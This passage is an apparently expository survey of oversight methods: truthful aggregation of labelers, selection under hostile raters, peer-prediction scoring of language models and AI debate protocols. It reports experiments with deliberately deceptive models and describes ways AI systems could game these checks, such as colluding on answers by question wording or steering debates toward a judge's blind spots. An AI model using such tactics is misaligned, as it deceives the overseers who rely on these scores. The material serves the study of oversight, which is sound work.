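Preventing all such lies can greatly reduce the benefit to labelers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* labelers may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, or a tenth with ten labelers. Their proof treats each response as a candidate in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed candidates. If the rule follows one labeler, the other nine may get nothing,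 and if it considers only two responses, both may be bad for everyone. Following a labeler chosen at random is also strategyproof, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this as its main example.

The median becomes available again if the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. Under that assumption, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose the following procedure:

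1. Estimate from each labeler's comparisons how much weight that labeler gives to each feature.
2. Surround each estimate with a margin of error.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, and repeat this for all the values within the margins.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The procedure is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median and create small opportunities to lie. With *d* features and *n* comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), as long as the comparisons cover the range of possible behaviour well. The loss in average benefit is at most of the order

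√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*).

The first term arises because the median of the labelers' weights differs from their average, and it shrinks as more labelers join. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of labelers. To keep it constant while doubling the number of labelers, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each. The factor *k* stays in the bound even if all the labelers want exactly the same thing, so the developer may be accepting a weaker guarantee to protect against a conflict that doesn't exist.

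The assumption that the qualities of a response can be adjusted independently is a strong one. The lie about politeness worked because the available responses forced a choice between politeness and brevity. Real responses often involve such choices, since a thorough answer, for example, is rarely the shortest one.

### Choosing good items when most raters are hostile

All of these rules fail if most raters are hostile. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) show in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that a manager can still pick out good items by rating a few herself.

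The basic model has *n* raters and *n* items, such as pieces of training data, and each item has a quality between 0 and 1. At least a fraction α of the raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The manager does not know which raters are reliable. She wants the best fraction β of the items and will accept a selection whose average quality is up to ε below that of the truly best ones.

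The method relies on the fact that reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one large group with similar opinions. Hostile raters can form groups too, but there is room for at most 1/α separate groups of that size. If a fifth of the raters are reliable, the manager has to choose between at most five groups. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each rater about *k* items, chosen at random, and cap the number of ratings per rater and per item at 2*k*.
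2. Enter the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Most cells are blank and count as zero.
3. Compute a second table that estimates which items each rater would put in the top fraction β, including items the rater never saw. This table should fit the actual ratings as closely as possible, but a limit on its nuclear norm (a measure of how complicated its pattern is) forces many rows to resemble each other.
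4. After all the ratings are in, have the manager rate about *k*₀ items, chosen at random.
5. Score each row of the second table by how highly the manager rated the items it selects, and keep the best fraction α of the rows.
6. Average these rows and turn the average into a definite selection by a random procedure, repeating that procedure if the selection does noticeably worse on a second set of the manager's ratings.

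Step 3 is necessary because each rater sees so few items that two raters usually have none in common, and the manager cannot compare them directly. Each row can also select only a fraction β of the items, because otherwise a spammer could gain influence by giving top marks to half the items when honest raters would give them to a tenth.

The method succeeds with at least 99 percent probability if

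*k* ≥ Ω(1/(βα³ε⁴)) and *k*₀ ≥ Ω(log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)).

The symbol Ω means that the required number is some constant times the expression in brackets. Neither bound depends on the number of items, so the manager does not have to rate more of them when the dataset grows from a million items to a billion.

The first bound is still very large. Suppose a fifth of the raters are reliable, the manager wants the best fifth of the items, and she accepts a shortfall of 0.1. If we ignore the unknown constants, each rater would need to rate 6.25 million items, and the manager about 2,800. Halving the permitted shortfall multiplies the raters' work by 16 and the manager's by a little more than 4. Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies the raters' work by 8 but hardly affects the manager's.

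Steinhardt and colleagues think the bound for raters can probably be improved, perhaps to around log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²), or about 800 ratings in the same example, but they leave this open. The manager's bound is already close to the minimum. When α is no larger than β, any method needs at least 1/(βε²) ratings from her, or 500 here, again up to a constant.

A more general version allows for *m* items, where *m* is at least *n*, and any failure probability δ. The requirements are then

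*k* ≥ Ω(log³(1/δ)/(βα³ε⁴) × *m*/*n*) and *k*₀ ≥ Ω(log(1/(αβεδ))/(βε²)).

Reliable raters no longer have to match the manager's ratings. They only have to prefer, on average, the items that she clearly prefers, so some can be stricter than others. But the guarantee is weaker when they agree with her only weakly. If items are either good or bad and each reliable rating is right 60 percent of the time, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall rises from ε to 6ε. Restoring the original limit requires dividing ε by 6, which multiplies the raters' work by about 1,300.

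### Why the manager has to rate some items herself

If more than half of the raters are reliable, their group can be identified by its size, because no other group can contain a majority. If the reliable raters are a minority, hostile raters can form groups that imitate theirs perfectly. In the example with five groups, suppose the reliable raters favour one fifth of the items. Each of the other four groups favours a different fifth and otherwise behaves as the reliable raters do, including in how often its members disagree with one another. The five groups then differ only in which items they favour, so no algorithm can tell from the ratings alone which group is reliable.

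The manager can use her own ratings to identify the honest group. If she rates 50 random items, she will see about ten from each group's selection, and those from the honest group's selection should be clearly better on average. She does not have to catch individual liars or estimate anyone's accuracy. Because she chooses the items after the raters have finished, they cannot tell which ones she will check, whereas a bookkeeper can learn to spot a planted shortage if it is always $100.

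The guarantee covers average quality. If items are either good or worthless, a shortfall of 0.1 allows a tenth of the selection to be worthless, and hostile raters may be able to choose which worthless ones get in. That might be acceptable for ordinary training data, but not if a few poisoned examples could give a model a hidden behaviour.

The assumption that reliable raters err independently would also be less likely to hold for AI judges. Judges that share a mistake agree on the wrong answer, and if all the competent judges share it, no group has the right answer for the manager to choose. A small trusted sample would at least reveal the problem. In Kohli's experiments, about 200 items with known answers were enough for a stable estimate of how many independent votes a panel was worth.

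The manager's ratings may be noisy, but they have to be right on average. If she is fooled by the same bad items that one of the hostile groups favors, the algorithm will select that group's items. If she cannot judge even a small sample, as with work beyond any available expert, she cannot tell the five groups apart. Schemes that pay raters for agreeing with their peers are meant for such cases, but they depend on the raters wanting the payment.

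## Scoring answers when nobody knows the truth

When nobody can judge even a small sample of answers, we can compare a rater's report only with other raters' reports. Peer prediction does this by scoring each report on how well it helps predict the others, rather than simply on whether it agrees with them.

### Why paying for agreement fails

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser developed the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005) for settings such as websites that ask customers to review products. In the worked example in their 2004 draft, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product gives 85 percent of its buyers a good experience, and a bad one 45 percent.

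A buyer who has a bad experience will suspect that the product is bad, but she should still think the next buyer has a 54 percent chance of a good experience. If the website pays her for matching the next buyer's report, she can expect to earn more by saying "good".

Under peer prediction, the website turns her report into a forecast of the next buyer's report and scores the forecast. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast of 54 percent "good" and 46 percent "bad", which is what an honest buyer with a bad experience would expect. A report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71 and 29 percent. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next buyer actually reports. If the next buyer is honest, her honest report of "bad" earns on average

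0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69,

and a false report of "good" earns

0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the logarithm, forecasters expect the highest score from stating the probabilities they believe. The website can add a constant to every score so that nobody has to pay. It can also multiply the scores to make careful rating worth the effort or to outweigh a bribe of limited size.

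A scoring scheme can reward honesty only if different experiences lead to different expectations about the next buyer. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for economic theory, describes a grading scheme that did not meet this condition. The scheme scored graders against a quantity constructed to be independent of what they had seen, so it could not reward honesty.

The website's operator also has to know the probabilities in the example, and the buyers have to agree with those probabilities. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating them from past ratings and letting raters who disagree also report their own beliefs, preferably before they try the product.

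Even then, honesty is best only if the others are honest. Suppose all buyers say "good" whatever their experience. Each then earns ln 0.71 = −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when everyone is honest, and a lone buyer who said "bad" would earn only −0.62. This uninformative strategy is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays more than honesty. The website can remove this advantage by charging each buyer an amount equal to some other buyer's score, so that all payments sum to zero. As a group, the buyers then earn the same total whether they are honest or always say "good".

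### Answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require the designer to know any probabilities. Respondents give their own answer and also estimate what percentage of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

ln(share of respondents who gave it ÷ average share that respondents predicted),

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer therefore scores well if it is more common than people predicted. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

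The method works because people's own experience affects what they expect others to say. In the product example, buyers with a bad experience expect 46 percent of the others to say "bad", while buyers with a good experience expect 29 percent. If the product is bad and there are very many buyers, 55 percent say "bad", while the average prediction is 37.5 percent. "Bad" then scores 0.38 and "good" scores −0.30. If the product is good, "bad" scores −0.73 and "good" scores 0.22. A buyer with a bad experience thinks the product is bad with 79 percent probability, so on average she scores 0.15 by answering "bad" and −0.19 by answering "good".

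The respondents still need a common prior, but the designer does not have to know it. Prelec's result applies to large groups, and later researchers adapted the method to small ones.

### Two inspectors and a flaw

Bergemann and colleagues use peer scoring to control what AI agents do as well as what they report. In a version of their example with invented details, two agents inspect a software release that has a 50 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, neither agent finds a flaw. If it is not, exactly one of them does, and each is equally likely to find it. Both agents want to ship the release either way, but the developer wants to ship it only if it is sound.

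An agent that finds a flaw knows that the other found none, while an agent that finds nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing. The developer treats each agent's report as a forecast of the other's report and scores it by another proper rule. The score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to the other agent's report, minus the sum of the squared probabilities in the forecast.

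| Agent's report | Score if the other reports no flaw | Score if the other reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 2 × ⅔ − 5/9 = 7/9 | 2 × ⅓ − 5/9 = 1/9 |
| Flaw | 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 | 2 × 0 − 1 = −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found nothing scores ⅔ × 7/9 + ⅓ × 1/9 = 5/9 by saying so. If it invents a flaw, it scores ⅔ × 1 − ⅓ × 1 = 1/3. An agent that found a flaw scores 1 by reporting it and 7/9 by hiding it. Being honest scores 2/9 more in both cases.

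The agents' wish to ship could still distort their reports. The developer therefore subtracts from each agent's reward whatever it gains from shipping, and sets an unlimited penalty for departing from the decision the two reports imply.

In general, the advantage of honesty is the squared distance between the beliefs that go with the two reports, which here is (⅓)² + (⅓)² = 2/9. Multiplying the scores by a large enough constant makes this advantage outweigh any fixed gain from lying. If the beliefs differed by only one percentage point, the constant would have to be about 1,100 times as large. The agents do not need a common prior, but the developer must know what each kind of agent believes about the other.

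Honesty is not the only equilibrium here either. Suppose neither agent inspects anything, and each randomly reports "no flaw" with probability 5/6 and "flaw" otherwise. Both reports then earn 2/3 on average, so neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour. Honest agents also earn 2/3 on average.

Collusion could do more damage. If both agents always reported "no flaw", each would earn 7/9, and the developer would ship every flawed release. An agent could earn 1 by breaking this agreement, so it would last only if the agents could enforce it.

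### A language model as the forecaster

These schemes suit questions with a short list of possible answers. When the answer is a page of reasoning, no designer could write down the probability of every answer another model might give. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) gets the probabilities from a language model, which can assign a probability to any text.

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. One of them acts as the source and another as the target, while a separate model, the expert, forecasts the target's answer. The expert's forecast gives a probability for that answer before it reads the source's answer, and another afterwards. The source earns

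log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

The expert predicts the target's answer before and after reading the source's answer. The source earns ln 2, or about 0.69, if reading its answer doubles the probability the expert gave to the target's actual answer, and loses the same amount if that probability halves. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target with every expert. Targets earn nothing, but participants do not know which role they are playing when they answer. The expert earns the sum of the logs of its two probabilities, so its best choice is to state the probabilities it believes.

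The intuition is that a model that solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a model that fails to solve it is little help in predicting a successful model's answer.

The first theorem, which adapts a result by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu, assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Honest answers and honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant or expert a higher expected score. The scoring program does not need the prior as an input.

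The proof works because a source's average score in equilibrium is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Changing or withholding parts of an answer cannot increase this quantity. If all participants give the same empty answer, an expert that has come to expect it gives it a probability of 1 both times, so the subtraction leaves everyone with a score of zero. This removes the reward that Miller's buyers could earn by always saying "good".

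But other equilibria can score as well as honesty. Suppose all participants answer yes-or-no questions with the opposite of what they believe. Their answers predict each other as well as honest answers would, so an expert that has adjusted to the pattern gives them the same scores. No one can tell from the answers alone whether the participants are all honest or all lying in this way.

The expert also has to adjust to what the participants do. Suppose the expert in the earlier product example keeps its original beliefs, but the participants all say "bad" regardless of their experience. The expert gives "bad" a 35 percent probability at first and 46 percent after seeing another participant say "bad", so each participant earns nearly 0.3. Honest participants would average only 0.015. In the experiments, the expert sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, which lets it adjust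 somewhat. A frozen expert with three examples may still miss a pattern the participants have settled on.

### Whether the expert must be honest

Qiu and colleagues write in one caption that they assume the experts are honest, but elsewhere that experts need not be. The theory and the experiments differ on this point. In the theory, the expert earns its own score, which makes honest forecasts its best choice. The expert must therefore respond to the score, but need not be honest by nature.

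Qiu and colleagues did not train the expert on that score in their experiments. They considered this unnecessary because weak models work well as experts and tend not to be deceptive, so the experiments assume an honest expert. A developer using the method would have to be confident that the expert is honest or train it on its score. Either way, the expert has to be competent at judging how one answer bears on another, even if it could not answer the question itself.

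### A large pool instead of a shared prior

The shared prior matters most when models have learned the same mistake. In an invented example, an expert expects 75 percent of models to repeat a popular myth. The expert raises this estimate to 80 percent after seeing another model repeat the myth, or lowers it to 60 percent after seeing a correct answer. A source that knows the truth and shares these expectations scores 0.05 on average for giving the correct answer and −0.05 for repeating the myth.

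Suppose the source also knows that the myth is common in the training data, and thinks the target will repeat it with 90 percent probability. The correct answer then earns the source −0.15 on average, while the myth earns 0.04. The source scores higher by giving an answer it knows is false, because the expert underestimates how common the mistake is.

The second theorem by Qiu and colleagues drops the shared prior. It assumes instead that the beliefs of all participants and experts are independent draws from the same distribution. With enough of them, individual differences average out, and a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs no longer pays. (The scoring changes slightly, because it averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.) The theorem requires the number of experts *m* and the number of participants *n* both to be at least

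16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε × ln((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/ε + |*A*|/δ).

Here |*A*| is the number of possible answers, *I*₀ limits how strongly participants' answers can depend on each other, and *L*₀ limits how far two agents' beliefs about an answer can differ. Then, with probability 1 − δ, nobody can gain more than ε by being dishonest while everyone else is honest. Unlike the first theorem, this one does not show that honesty scores at least as well as other equilibria.

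The pool has to be very large. With four possible answers, *I*₀ + *L*₀ = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula requires about 720 participants and 720 experts. However, a step in the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε. Using ε² throughout raises the requirement to about 8,300 of each. If the answers can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, as in one of the paper's examples, even the original formula with ε requires about 800,000 of each.

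The training experiment used four participants, all copies of the same model, and one expert, a much smaller model from another family. Their beliefs were hardly independent draws from one distribution, so the theorem gives the experiments little support. Even a large pool might not be enough, since models trained on much the same text share many beliefs. The nine AI judges in Kohli's panel, for instance, were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

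### Undoing training in deception

For their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues combined existing tests into 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas and rewrote them to require free-form answers. They fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to restore it without using the answer key.

The participants were four copies of Llama, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, with 135 million parameters. The researchers paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question, then trained the deceptive model on 120,000 such pairs to make the higher-scoring answer more likely. They used the answer key only to measure accuracy afterwards.

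The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on an AI judge's verdicts, whether the judge was the same SmolLM model or a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. This is the strongest practical evidence for the method, because the expert was about a sixtieth of the size of the model being trained.

Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method withstands optimization pressure. But the pairs came from a fixed set of answers, and only one participant in four had instructions to deceive. The models in Wang's experiment could keep trying new answers to find the ones their judges overrated, but the model trained here could not do this with the expert. The experiment also did not let several participants and an expert adapt to one another. The first theorem shows that models gain nothing by leaving the honest equilibrium, but not that training will reach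 it. The experiment shows only that one round of training moved a model in the right direction.

### Small experts and large judges

Further experiments compared honest and deceptive versions of the same model. The participants had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and the experts and judges had between 0.135 and 7 billion. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, the judge's scores identified honest answers less accurately than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew.

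Identifying correct answers is a different test, because an honest model can be wrong. The table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with correctness for participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36B | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
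| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did better than the judges with small models but worse with large ones. The largest judge got the best result in the table, so a developer with a judge about as capable as the participants should probably use the judge.

Qiu and colleagues explain the advantage of weak experts by comparing them to jurors. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so an informant's testimony changes little, whereas a weak juror depends on the informant, so misleading testimony makes the juror's predictions noticeably worse. This explains why a strong expert's scores would carry little information, but not why they would favor worse answers, as they did at 7 billion parameters.

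An expert's size also doesn't reliably predict how well it will work. When the participants were Qwen models with 7 billion parameters, an expert with 0.36 billion parameters scored the honest participant above the deceptive one on 78.5 percent of questions. A Qwen expert with 7 billion parameters did so on 74.1 percent, and one with 3 billion did so on only 44.3 percent, which is worse than chance.

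The correlations in the table are low partly because they compare a continuous score with a yes-or-no result. When Qiu and colleagues averaged by subject, the overall correlation between score and accuracy rose to 0.50. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge.

### When most participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's by varying the number of deceivers among four Llama participants. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, deceptive participants outscored honest ones once they made up at least half of the group. With a 0.36-billion-parameter SmolLM expert, honest participants still scored higher when the group was evenly split, but the results were mixed with three deceivers out of four. Even in that group, if only one participant switched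 from deception to honesty, its score rose on average.

Another test used participants from three model families, half of them honest and half deceptive. Weaker experts again resisted deception better. They also did so when the deceiver was a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people. These results make it unlikely that the method only rewards agreement with the majority.

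But the deceivers in these experiments did not coordinate. Each made up its own convincing falsehood, and separate falsehoods predict one another poorly. Participants that agreed on a false story would be much more predictable. The theorems also cover only one participant departing from honesty at a time, and Qiu and colleagues leave protection against collusion to further research.

### Scoring several questions together

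Another way to avoid rewarding empty answers is to score several similar questions together. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) analyses such schemes, which do not require the designer to know participants' beliefs or participants to predict each other's answers.

A later scheme by Yuqing Kong uses a quantity called determinant mutual information, and *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies the scheme to language models. In its simplest form, two models answer four yes-or-no questions, divided into two pairs. A pair counts as 1 if both models change their answer in the same direction from the first question to the second, −1 if they change in opposite directions, and 0 if either model gives the same answer to both questions. The models' score is the product of the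 two pairs' values, so a model that always says "yes" earns nothing.

If the questions concern four separate products like the one in Miller's example, honest reports score 0.0064 on average. A model that reverses a random fraction *r* of its answers multiplies this average by (1 − 2*r*)². Honesty is then a best choice whatever the other model does, not just when the other is honest. But reversing every answer also gives a factor of 1, so a model that always lies scores as well as an honest one, as it does under the expert's scores.

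When the number of questions is fixed in advance, at least four are needed. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) proves that with three or fewer, any unbiased score of this type is zero on average. With four or five yes-or-no questions, Kong's measure is the only possible one, apart from its scale.

The analysis also assumes that participants can tell the questions apart only by what they have learned about the answers. This assumption fails for language models because they can read the questions. Two models could agree to say "yes" when a question has an even number of words and "no" otherwise, so that their answers always match. If half the questions have an even number of words, the models earn 0.25 on average, about 40 times as much as honest reports earn in the example.

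### Agreement is not truth

Peer prediction rewards models for reporting what they believe, and those beliefs may be false. If every participant has learned the same wrong date for a battle, they can all answer honestly and still be wrong. The method cannot detect this error because the correct date never appears among the answers.

The scores are also only relative. They can show that one model's answers are more informative than another's, but even the top-scoring model's answers may be poor. A developer deciding whether a model is good enough to release still needs some other standard.

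Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of tasks with known answers. This test could also reveal subjects where the scores are misleading, as they were in general knowledge. But the developer would have to assume that an expert that works on those tasks will also work on questions that nobody can answer.

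## Debate before a judge who makes mistakes

A judge who cannot assess a whole answer may still be able to assess a small part of it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to find the part that matters. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner, which gets the reward. The judge, who can be a person or another model, needs much less competence than someone who assesses the answer without a debate, but still has to decide in good faith.

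### From a code change to a version number

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a company's software. Alice, the AI system that wrote the change, says it works. Bob, a second AI system, wins if the judge finds that it doesn't.

1. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
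2. Alice goes through the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. Bob disputes a single step, where the function calls a library (a package of ready-made code). He says the library does not behave as Alice claims.
4. Alice cites the library's documentation.
5. Bob replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge looks up the version number and declares a winner without reading the rest of the code. This can greatly reduce how much the judge has to check. If a program runs for 1,024 steps and each round halves the number of steps in dispute, only one step is left after ten rounds.

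Judging one step can be enough because Bob wants to win, so he will steer the debate toward a fault if the code has one. If the code is correct, any step he picks will hold up. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares this to Go, where a game between strong players follows only one of countless possible sequences of moves but is still evidence about which moves were best.

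A judge who sees only the last step can miss a trick that spans several steps. For instance, Alice might define a term differently in different parts of her argument, so that each part is true but the whole is not. Buhl and colleagues note that some versions of debate prevent this by letting the debaters cross-examine each other, but the version their argument relies on does not.

### Flaws that nobody can find

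Bob may also know that Alice is wrong without knowing where her argument fails. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people, described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. She then divides whichever interval Bob disputes into ten smaller ones, and so on. Bob can only guess which interval contains a factor, and after one wrong guess he is disputing a true claim, so he loses even though both debaters know that the number is not prime.

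Letting Bob win by insisting that there must be a flaw somewhere would not help, because he could say the same about a long, correct argument.

### Putting probabilities on the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that they are true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and breaks it down further. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining subclaim is true.

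Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps that all need to be right, and one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step then has a 99 percent chance of being right, although the conclusion is certainly false. Alice picks a step and says that 99 percent is too low. If the judge finds the step correct, she earns 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and if not, she loses 0.99. On average she earns

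0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0,

so Bob has defeated the argument without locating the flaw.

In longer debates, Alice also earns a reward each round for correctly predicting the direction in which Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one. These rewards grow each round, so if Bob lies early and has to return to the truth later, an honest Alice gains more from his reversal than she has lost so far.

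But Bob can give the same estimates when all 100 steps are right. Alice then earns 0.01 for whichever step she picks, hardly more than she would have earned with a false argument. She needs an argument that still holds if it contains one small error. Suppose she claims that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them really do. To deny this, Bob has to say that at least 10 of the 40 are wrong, so he must give at least one of them no more than a 75 percent chance of being right. Alice can pick that study and earn at least 0.25.

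Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, for any ε, changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The argument from 40 of 60 studies has ρ = 4, and the chain of 100 steps has ρ = 100.

Their main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can earn at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average by being honest, where *d* is the depth of the debate, whatever Bob does. But for any strategy Alice might choose, Bob has a reply that limits her average reward over all questions to

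(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

Bob can make η as small as he likes by computing more. This limit holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable and nobody can find their flaws, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the theorem that came from the first version's definition of stability.

The requirements are still strict. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 5, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096, so η must be smaller than that for honesty to stand out. The general method also requires Bob to consider every combination of true and false subclaims. Going from three subclaims to ten multiplies the bound on his computation by about seven million.

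In a comment on the summary *Prover-Estimator Debate* by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes admired the mathematics but argued that it should not much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are. The protocol avoids being fooled by obfuscated arguments partly by rejecting honest arguments that look the same, whereas the original problem was to tell the two apart. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but leave open how often that happens in practice. Irving also says that Bob has to know what Alice knows, for example because both are the same model. A much stronger Alice could lead Bob into arguments that he cannot assess.

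### Checking a few studies at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Alice states which of her subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim for the next round.

Suppose Alice says that 40 of the 60 studies support the drug, but no more than 30 do. She is wrong about at least 10 of those 40, so if Bob picks one at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a mistake. If she had claimed only 31, one mistake would overturn her conclusion that most of the studies support the drug, and Bob might have to check all 31 to find it, so the protocol rules out arguments like that.

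Alice has to defend a false subclaim with a further argument, so Bob needs to be lucky in every round to keep following the error. His chance of following it through all five rounds is at least 1 in 1,024. Running about 3,070 debates would give a 95 percent chance of catching a false claim. That is far fewer than the nearly 780 million final claims in an argument that splits 60 ways five times.

In this protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, and the guarantee holds for each individual question. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy, and the limit on her reward is an average over questions. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of queries cannot be reduced much further if the protocol treats the judge as a black box, learning about the judge's opinions only by asking.

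### When the judge is wrong

All these proofs treat the judge's answers to the final questions as the truth. The theorems show that a debate leads to the conclusion the judge would have reached by considering every branch of the argument, but that conclusion could still be wrong.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model that imitates human judges would decide the debates. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, but the developer would have to show that systematic errors stay below some limit, both in the human judges' decisions and in the model's imitation of them.

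The kind of error a judge makes can matter more than how often the judge makes errors. In an invented example, one judge picks the wrong side at random 20 percent of the time. An honest debater still wins 80 percent of debates, so training continues to favour honesty. A second judge makes mistakes about only one kind of claim, which comes up in 1 percent of ordinary questions. This judge is more dangerous despite the lower error rate, because a dishonest debater who can steer every argument towards that kind of claim wins every time.

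Testing a judge on ordinary questions can therefore be misleading. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that skilled debaters may produce a very different set of final questions from the ones people normally face. Debaters may also be able to exploit errors that have no obvious pattern. If a frozen AI judge always misjudges the same scattered 1 percent of claims, its errors seem random in a test, but debaters can exploit them if they learn which claims those are.

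Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, applied the problem to prover-estimator debate. Suppose people always rate positive-sounding claims as probable and negative-sounding ones as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can choose their tone. If Bob gives the true probabilities, the judge will disagree with him. If he predicts the judge's answers, his estimates will contradict one another, and Alice earns a reward for pointing this out. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue because it can corrupt the judgments that debate is supposed to speed up.

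In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at AISI, describes how debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's blind spots. Carro, Mester and colleagues write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) that a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata shows that systematic errors could let the dishonest side win. Voudouris suggests juries as a partial remedy, but a shared bias can make a jury worse than a single juror.

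Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates on subjects such as mathematics, where the answers are known, to measure how often judges go wrong. They concede that the results may not carry over to other subjects and that nobody knows how low the error has to be. They also suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to misjudge. They expect good human judgment to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong version of the whole argument.

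### People as judges

The main experiments use a simpler kind of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange and nobody narrows the dispute to a single step. They test whether hearing both sides helps the judge, and leave the protocols above largely untested. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from only one AI system. In the experiments with human judges, that system argues for an assigned answer, which may be wrong.

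In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story and the judges could not. Debate helped both human and AI judges answer questions about the story. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when judges can also see the text, which suggests that some of the advantage came from debaters supplying evidence.

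In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) looked for judges with strong prior beliefs. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed claims about the disease in 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, each with three rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments before and after each type of session.

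| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

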